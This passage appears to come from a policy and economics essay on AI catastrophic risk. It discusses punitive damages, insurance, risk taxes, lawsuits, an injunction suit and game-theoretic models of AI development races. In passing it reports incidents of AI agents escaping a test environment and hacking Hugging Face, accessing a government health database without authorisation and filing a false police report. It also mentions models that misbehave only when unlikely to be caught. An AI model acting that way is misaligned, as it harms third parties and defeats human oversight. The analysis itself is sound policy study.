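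In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Hugging Face could seek compensation from OpenAI for the cost of the break-in. Under Weil's proposal, a court could also make OpenAI pay for the risk that agents behaving this way would have caused a catastrophe.

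The size of the award depends on two estimates. CT is the total compensation that the developer could expect to pay for all the accidents that courts can deal with, and N is the expected harm that they could never compensate. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that a developer's expected punitive damages should fall when it reduces N. They should generally stay the same when it reduces only CT. The simplest rule that has this effect is

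punitive damages = N × C / CT

where C is the compensation owed in the case before the court. Each accident carries a share of the uncompensated risk in proportion to its size. Averaged over all the accidents that might happen, C equals CT, so the developer expects to pay exactly N.

In the release decision, N is $48.5 billion, which is the expected harm of $50 billion minus the $1.5 billion that the company expects to lose. Suppose the model might also cause a separate, smaller accident that does $2 billion of damage. If the chance of that accident is 10%, CT is $0.2 billion and the punitive award is $48.5 billion × 2 / 0.2, or $485 billion. The table shows the results when the smaller accident is less likely. The company cannot pay more than $1.5 trillion in total, and the expected cost includes the $1.5 billion it already expected to lose in the catastrophe.

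| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive award under the rule | Company's total expected cost | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $485bn | $50.2bn | No |
| 5% | $970bn | $50.1bn | No |
| 2% | $2,425bn | $31.5bn | No |
| 1% | $4,850bn | $16.5bn | Yes |
| 0.1% | $48,500bn | $3.0bn | Yes |

The proposal reverses the decision as long as the smaller accident has more than about a 1.2% chance of happening. Below that, the award is far more than the company could pay, so the company is judgment-proof again. The method therefore works only for dangers that usually give some warning.

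The rule could also encourage companies to prevent only the smaller accidents that serve as warnings. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might do this without doing much about the catastrophe. The rule gives some protection against this, since halving the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% doubles the award and saves the company almost nothing. But a company that cut the chance to 1% would save more than $30 billion, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely.

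Weil argues that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two kinds of harm are linked. An agent that hacks a company to finish a task has something in common with an agent that escapes human control altogether, so preventing one should help prevent the other. A court can learn much less about that danger from a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the top row of the table is more than 240 times the compensation. If the award were nine times the compensation, the company's total expected cost would be only $3.5 billion, and it would release the model. Courts may also consider harm that could have happened, which gives Weil's side an argument,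 but an award on this scale would be new.

Someone also has to estimate N, and experts disagree about AI risk by more than a factor of ten. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm would be $5 billion and the company would be free to go ahead.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His case is strong for ordinary accidents, because the company knows its product best and no official has to estimate the danger in advance. It is weaker for uninsurable catastrophes, because a jury would have to make much the same estimate as a regulator, probably with less expertise.

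### Compulsory insurance

Another remedy is to require companies to have insurance before they release a dangerous model. The insurance increases the amount victims can collect, and the premium makes the company pay for part of the risk even if no disaster happens. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a framework in which the amount of insurance rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

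Suppose the company must insure against $500 billion of damage beyond what it could pay itself. A premium that matched the risk would be 0.1% of that, or $0.5 billion. The company's expected cost would rise from $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and it would still release the model. The required cover would have to reach about $18.5 trillion before the premium led the company to decide against release.

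Insurers are unlikely to sell that much cover. CBS News reports that Anthropic doubts it can get adequate insurance even for ordinary liability for its models, because insurers have no history of writing policies for AI risks. Without past claims, they have little basis for setting a price. Some are moving to exclude these risks instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

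If a government required a company to insure an AI model and no insurer would cover it, the requirement would in effect ban the model. A ban might be right for a very dangerous system, but insurers could refuse for other reasons, such as fear of many claims at once.

A more modest requirement could still be useful. Insurers could inspect developers' security and charge less to those that protect their models well, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. That would help most with thefts and break-ins costing millions or billions of dollars, which are common enough for insurers to learn from.

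When insurance is scarce, governments sometimes limit what a company owes. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. Under the same cap, the AI company's expected liability would fall from $1.5 billion to $16 million. Such a law would guarantee victims some money but give the company less financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

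### A tax on risk

A government could instead charge the company, before the release, for the harm the release is expected to cause. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The company would owe $50 billion for a release that earns it $20 billion, so it would hold the model back.

The company pays the tax in advance, so it doesn't matter that it couldn't pay after a catastrophe or that the courts might not survive one. Victims also don't have to prove anything. The tax strongly rewards prevention. The $1 billion safeguard that saved the company $0.3 billion under strict liability would cut its tax bill by $10 billion.

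To set this tax, the tax office would have to know the risk, and a tenfold error would turn the $50 billion charge into $5 billion or $500 billion. Computing power or revenue would be much easier to measure, but a tax on either would treat careful and careless developers the same, so it would make AI more expensive without giving anyone a reason to make it safer. A company might also move its work to a country without the tax, which would still leave people everywhere exposed to the danger.

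An accurate tax could still block a useful product, because innovators keep only a small part of the value they create. Suppose customers would gain $100 billion from the model beyond what they pay for it. Releasing it would leave society $70 billion better off after subtracting the expected harm, but the company would refuse to pay a $50 billion tax to earn $20 billion. Any remedy that charges developers for all of the harm has this effect. A government could correct this by subsidising the most useful releases, but it would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the danger.

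### What the law requires now

Current cases in American courts mostly concern injuries to individuals, which the companies could afford to pay for. None involves a $50 trillion claim. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 accuse OpenAI of putting its public image ahead of safety before a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

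Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (Top Class Actions, 2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. This would get around limited liability, although no individual's fortune would cover much of the damage from a true catastrophe.

Suits of this kind are becoming more common, but it is unclear whether they will succeed. The law professor Eric Goldman told Michigan Public (2026) that he rejects treating chatbots as defective products because he sees the cases as attempts to regulate speech. His objection applies much more strongly to a chatbot's advice than to an agent that breaks into a computer.

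Legislators have made only limited changes. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that develops or uses AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would instead protect developers who publish technical information from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors. Each bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

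In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove what caused their injuries. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps some of the same help for victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can also presume that a defect caused the injury if the technology makes this too difficult to prove and the link is likely. The directive only compensates people for harm that has happened, so companies owe nothing under it for a catastrophe that was narrowly avoided.

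### The suit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked a California court for an injunction to stop the danger from AI before it causes a disaster. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants.

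The groups want an order that would prevent each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the order would also forbid work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight. The groups are not asking for damages, so it does not matter that the companies could never pay for a catastrophe. In the example, an order would reverse the release decision by removing the $20 billion profit.

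The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the community's health or property. They cite recent incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database by an OpenAI agent and a false report to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model. They also cite the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors about uninsurable harm.

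Those incidents are evidence that the companies don't fully control their agents, but much weaker evidence that the next model will cause a catastrophe. The warnings provide some further evidence of that risk, but a company that faces a lawsuit over its candour has a reason to say less next time. The duty to disclose risks to investors encourages companies to keep reporting them.

The groups must also show that they have a right to sue, because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits claim they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this obstacle may be easier to overcome than the fact that no catastrophe has happened. Law360's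 *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

If the groups won, the judge would have to decide what counts as a more capable model. A new system might be better at programming and worse at biology, or equally capable but much cheaper to run. A freeze would stop safe and useful improvements along with dangerous ones, although the court could allow exceptions.

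Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Such orders would let OpenAI continue once it met the conditions, but they would not apply to its rivals, which could use the delay to catch up.

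## When competition leads to racing and when to restraint

When one developer slows down, whether by choice or under a court order, its rivals gain time to catch up. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the careful company has lost customers and the public is hardly any safer. Some formal models of this situation predict a race that no company can leave without serious losses, while others predict that companies that care only about profit will restrain each other. The results differ mainly because of the assumptions about how much the winner gains, how large the danger is, and whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

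### The race argument

The popular version is that if we don't build it, they will, as the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The first developer to build a very powerful AI system gains much more than the others.
2. A developer that takes fewer safety precautions gets there sooner.
3. Fewer precautions make a disaster more likely.
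4. A disaster hurts every developer, including the careful ones.
5. No developer can make its rivals slow down.

If all of these are true, each developer has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, and its rivals have a reason to do the same. They can all end up taking more risk than any of them wanted, without any of them getting further ahead. Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A race can be an equilibrium even when every player would prefer that they all slowed down.

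### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

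Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

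s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
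| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in these cases. A higher μ reduces it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If μ were 2, the 67% in the top right of the table would fall to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues find one situation in which extra teams reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

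More surprisingly, the danger increases when every team knows the others' capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, but it is less careful the smaller its lead, so the closest races are the most dangerous. If the lead is Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

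Each team in this model makes a single choice before the race ends, so no team can respond to a rival that cuts corners, or slow down on condition that the rival does too.

### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

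In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is rational. Suppose the winner earns 100 if its AGI is safe, a catastrophe costs every firm 50, and competition has raised the chance of catastrophe to 70%. Winning is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50, or −5, while losing to an equally careless rival is worth −35. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

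Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous. It is unclear whether today's AI industry is above the critical number, and so whether the money Anthropic raised from its share sale makes this kind of race safer or more dangerous.

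Firms may also gain from rules that bind all of them. A firm that slows down alone is less likely to win, but if a rule slows every firm equally, each keeps the same chance of winning and faces less danger. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that a company calling for industry-wide rules therefore need not be acting out of concern for the public. This would explain why some executives invest billions of dollars in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. It also makes such requests weak evidence of how much a company cares about the public.

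Even without a rule, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. A cautious government project could have the same effect. Mergers would also reduce the danger in this model, although customers might then pay higher prices.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms also deploy finished systems at an expected loss, because a catastrophe would hurt them just as much if their rival deployed instead. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each firm $1 trillion, and the firm that loses the race gets nothing. A firm would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the system is worth about $11 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than $122 billion. Between those values, which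 the paper calls the "suicide region", firms rush to deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Shared danger sometimes deters competitors. Armies have rarely used biological weapons, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that this is partly because the weapons are likely to infect whoever uses them. An army can avoid that danger by not using the weapon, but an AI company that holds back is still exposed to its rival's system.

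A company has a stronger incentive to go first if it thinks its rival is less careful. In the example, a firm that believes its system is one percentage point safer than its rival's would see a $10 billion benefit in going first (1% of $1 trillion). That covers the cost of deployment, so the firm would deploy a system with almost no commercial value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the leaders of Anthropic and xAI as people who justify competing in this way. Each of them could believe that their company is the most careful developer, but they can't all be right.

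These results assume that the rival will deploy anyway. The paper contrasts them with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before the race begins whether to develop AI safely. If the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first, holding back can be a stable outcome for both players.

### Firms that can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier".

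Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A is the sum of its past progress. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may increase with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

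Firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

so its own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance together, both earn more. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the safety threshold keep pace with it as it advances at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait immediately or race for a while first. Agreeing to pace doesn't guarantee safety, because if the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting, so they race.

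The comparison is easiest to follow when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If both firms race from a level start at the threshold, their profits grow at α − β a year, and each firm's expected discounted profit, measured in years of its starting profit, is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

If both pace, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger, and each firm gets

1 / (r − g(α − β))

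Pacing pays both firms at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. Firms therefore do better by racing as long as it adds more to their yearly growth than to their yearly chance of losing everything.

As an illustration, suppose α − β is 0.10, g is 0.5 and r is 0.12. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so pacing is worth as much as racing once the hazard reaches 5% a year. At a hazard of 4%, racing is worth 1/0.06, or 16.7 years of starting profit, and pacing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3. Both firms do better by racing, although a 4% annual hazard means about a 33% chance of disaster within a decade.

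This calculation counts only the firms' lost profits. A disaster that also cost other people about ten times the two firms' combined annual profit at the start would make this race a loss overall. This estimate discounts the harm to others at the same 12% and ignores any benefit to customers from faster progress. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took such losses into account.

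### Why a race can continue when both firms would rather stop

The 5% test compares what each firm earns if both race with what each earns if both pace. It doesn't show when racing stops being an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own speed.

If the hazard is below 5%, the firms can't sustain pacing, because it pays each of them less than racing, and either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. The 5% threshold is therefore also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium.

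Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard limit, (1 − g)α. A firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier. A firm with a lead can reduce the danger by slowing down until its rival catches up, but meanwhile its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α a year, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the limit is 15% a year.

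| Hazard if the frontier is above the threshold | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Payoff to each firm if both race | Payoff to each firm if both pace | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 33% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 10% a year | 63% | 8.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 86% | 4.5 | 14.3 | Pacing |

In the middle row, each firm would earn far more if both paced. But if each expects the other to race, both race, and neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone. Even selfish firms would stop racing if each had reason to believe the other would stop too, and an agreement or a law could give them that reason.

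A leader may be unwilling to slow down alone even when doing so would cost it very little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up earns only about 1.5% less than one that races from the start, but it still prefers to race if the rival will never slow down.

Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g were 0.8 in the example, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2% instead of 5%, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 6% instead of 15%. Patience also makes pacing easier when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. A company that urgently needs revenue is likely to behave like a less patient firm.

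The two approaches also disagree about smaller accidents. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, such accidents would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 10% rather than 4% would make pacing possible but not guarantee it, because racing would still be an equilibrium.

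### Hidden progress

To hold each other to a slower pace, firms have to notice when a rival speeds up, which is difficult because developers have models they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to include a lag L between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can tell. Even if the rival then starts racing, the cheater keeps its lead and earns more until a disaster happens.

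The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before, it is about eight months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, 17 months at 6% and nearly eight years at 10%. At 15% or more, pacing can survive any lag, while below 5% it isn't possible even with no lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

The firms could shorten the lag by giving an outside safety assessor standing access to their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an assessor such as the research organisation METR could let rivals know about progress before release.

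*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger in its model comes from crossing an unknown threshold, so stopping ends any further risk. When each firm can see exactly what the other does, there is a limit to how far the leader will go. When they observe each other very poorly, news that one firm has stopped may reach the other too late, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

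This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses only once. A team that knows its lead can use that knowledge only to judge how little safety it needs. When firms choose repeatedly, each can respond to what it sees the other do. AI developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so the repeated version is usually more realistic. But if one developer came close to building an AI that would give it a permanent lead, knowing who was ahead could become dangerous again, because its rivals might have no later chance to respond.

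### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who got furthest won a 100-point prize.

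Unsafe choices could lead to a setback. A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who won or tied and then had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

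The rules may explain part of the first result, because one unsafe choice in a nine-round race was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Even in the 90% treatment, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so some unsafe development was tempting at every level.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. In a level race, players who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just chosen unsafe development. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

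The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead took fewer risks if both had just chosen safe development, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern was different for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

The researchers found these patterns after the experiment, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival and played under the same rules. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt the rival and the public.

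If people do tend to copy their rivals, companies could sustain pacing, but one unsafe move could also start a race. Fernández Domingos and Han found something similar when they simulated four simple strategies. With a maximum risk of 10%, the simulation favoured always choosing unsafe development. At 60% and 90%, the most successful strategy was to copy the rival after the first move, which was unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%.

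### Sharing the winner's prize

If companies race because winning is so much better than losing, they should race less when the gap is smaller. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

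Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let w measure how little the firms value the donation. If w is 0, a firm thinks the donated money does as much good as winning the money itself. If w is 1, it places no value on the donation at all. The clause changes the enmity between firms from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

When two firms know each other's capabilities, with enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster without a clause is 67%. If they pledge half of the prize and w is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster to 45%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, because the prize is much more likely to survive and the loser also values the donation. If they pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to race, so the danger disappears and each firm gets 0.8.

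Firms gain more by joining a clause when the race is worse. With five firms instead of two, the expected payoff without a clause is only 0.03, so even a company that cared very little about the good causes would be better off pledging everything. Bova and colleagues find the same tendency across a wide range of cases.

However, the clause only reduces racing if the companies care about what the donations achieve. If they care only about their own profit, w is 1 and the formula leaves enmity at e, whatever share they pledge, because the donation makes winning less valuable without making losing any better.

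Paying the loser of a race to deploy AI would give even a selfish company a reason to slow down. In the deployment example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the value would raise the point at which firms rush to deploy from about $11 billion to $56 billion. If the loser got half, neither firm would want to go first. These payments would probably raise objections under competition law, because they could also weaken price competition.

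A windfall clause would also have to attract every serious competitor. One solution is a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed, so that no firm gives up its profits while a rival keeps racing for the whole prize. Making sure the winner pays is harder, because a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues are less worried about firms backing out when they learn who is ahead, because firms in their model rarely gain by doing so.

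### One prize, a known risk and a trade-off with safety

So far, no single company has taken over the AI market. OpenAI earned more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 and less in the second, but both companies grew. The race argument depends on more advanced AI being different, perhaps because a system that improves itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one. *Against Racing to AGI*, which is mainly about competition between countries, questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, companies would have less reason to take extreme risks, but they could still race if they mistakenly believed that it could.

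Companies can also race when the winner doesn't take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits as long as there is no disaster, and they still race when the hazard is low.

In all of these models, the danger is much easier to know than it is in reality. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A leader that overestimated its rival would take more risk than it needed to. With a true lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it could choose a safety level of 0.3, but if it thought its lead was only 0.1, it would choose 0.1. The chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%, even though the leader would have won at the higher safety level.

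Disagreement about the hazard can also cause a race, and the firm that most underestimates the danger can lead all the others to race. Suppose the true hazard in the earlier pacing example is 10% a year, and one firm knows this but the other thinks it is 3%. The optimistic firm races because it expects to profit. The other firm then races too, since slowing down alone isn't worthwhile when the hazard is below 15%.

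Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms, while the real industry has several leaders and many followers. In the model, a follower creates no extra danger until it reaches the frontier, so the leaders can slow down while others catch up. After that, restraint works only if the newcomers slow down too. If the makers of open-weight models were a year behind and refused to slow down, a complete pause by the leaders could hold back the frontier for about a year.

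The models also differ on how the speed of development affects safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate, whatever the companies do. But slowing development would slow safety research if researchers needed the newest AI systems to study their dangers, and would speed it up if companies moved idle computing power into safety research. The case for speed in *AI acceleration* depends on the same question, because if safety research advances at a fixed rate, companies that hurry get further ahead of it.

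Finally, safety does not always slow a company down or cost it money. *Information Hazards in AI Races* treats the trade-off between safety and performance as inherent, which fits cases such as a company delaying a release for two months of testing. But an agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a worse product, so fixing it helps the company compete. Competition can reward caution where customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, but it may do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen.

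## Where safety and security earn money

Customers already avoid agents that delete their files. The argument that prevention will offset the security threats is that the same demand will push developers to remove much more dangerous faults. A bank won't let an AI agent move money unless it trusts the agent to follow its instructions, so the developer that can show its agent is trustworthy wins the contract. To show this, the developer has to learn how to keep AI systems under control.

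Some safety research has been very profitable. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred one of these models' answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT.

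Sales also pay for safety work that few others could afford. Studying how a frontier model fails requires access to one, and developers need customers or very patient investors to keep training them. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical 5% of its revenue on safety, sales at the third-quarter rate would provide $3.4 billion a year. A cautious laboratory with nothing to sell would have no such income.

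Finally, a visible accident reduces a company's sales, and customers can leave the next day, without waiting for a court to find fault or an official to estimate the danger. If an accident would drive away a tenth of Anthropic's business for a year, the company would lose $6.8 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 5% to 2% would protect about $200 million of expected revenue. At Anthropic's margin of about 85%, that is about $170 million in profit, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much a year for the safeguard.

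### Who suffers and who can tell

Customers punish a developer for a harm that they suffer, or fear they will suffer, if someone can trace it to the product.

| Example of a harm | Does the customer suffer? | Can anyone trace it? | Does the market reward prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's database | Yes | Yes | Strongly |
| Criminals break in through a flaw in code that a model wrote a year earlier | Yes | Rarely | Weakly |
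| An agent with a harmless task breaks into a stranger's computers | No | Often | Only if bad publicity or lawsuits pass the cost back |
| A chatbot helps a terrorist to build a biological weapon | No | Rarely | Hardly at all |

Customers would pay for code without hidden flaws, but they can't tell which developer's model writes it, so a developer that spent money on the problem couldn't charge for the result. Independent tests that customers understood would help, because customers already want the protection.

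When an agent attacks a third party, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in, the developer's customers lose nothing. But they may worry that the agent could attack their own systems or that the victim will blame them, which gives the developer some reason to act.

The market can even discourage protection against biological weapons, since filters that stop a terrorist will sometimes also block a paying biologist. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies nevertheless added such safeguards in 2025. Fear of regulation or lawsuits, or the developers' own principles, probably mattered more than customer demand.

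Customers' demand for reliable AI gives some protection against loss of control, because small failures of control resemble large ones. But customers won't pay to remove faults they can't see, so a model that misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be caught would satisfy them.

### Which customers ask for safety

Demand also depends on who is buying. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares four markets in which developers could earn money.

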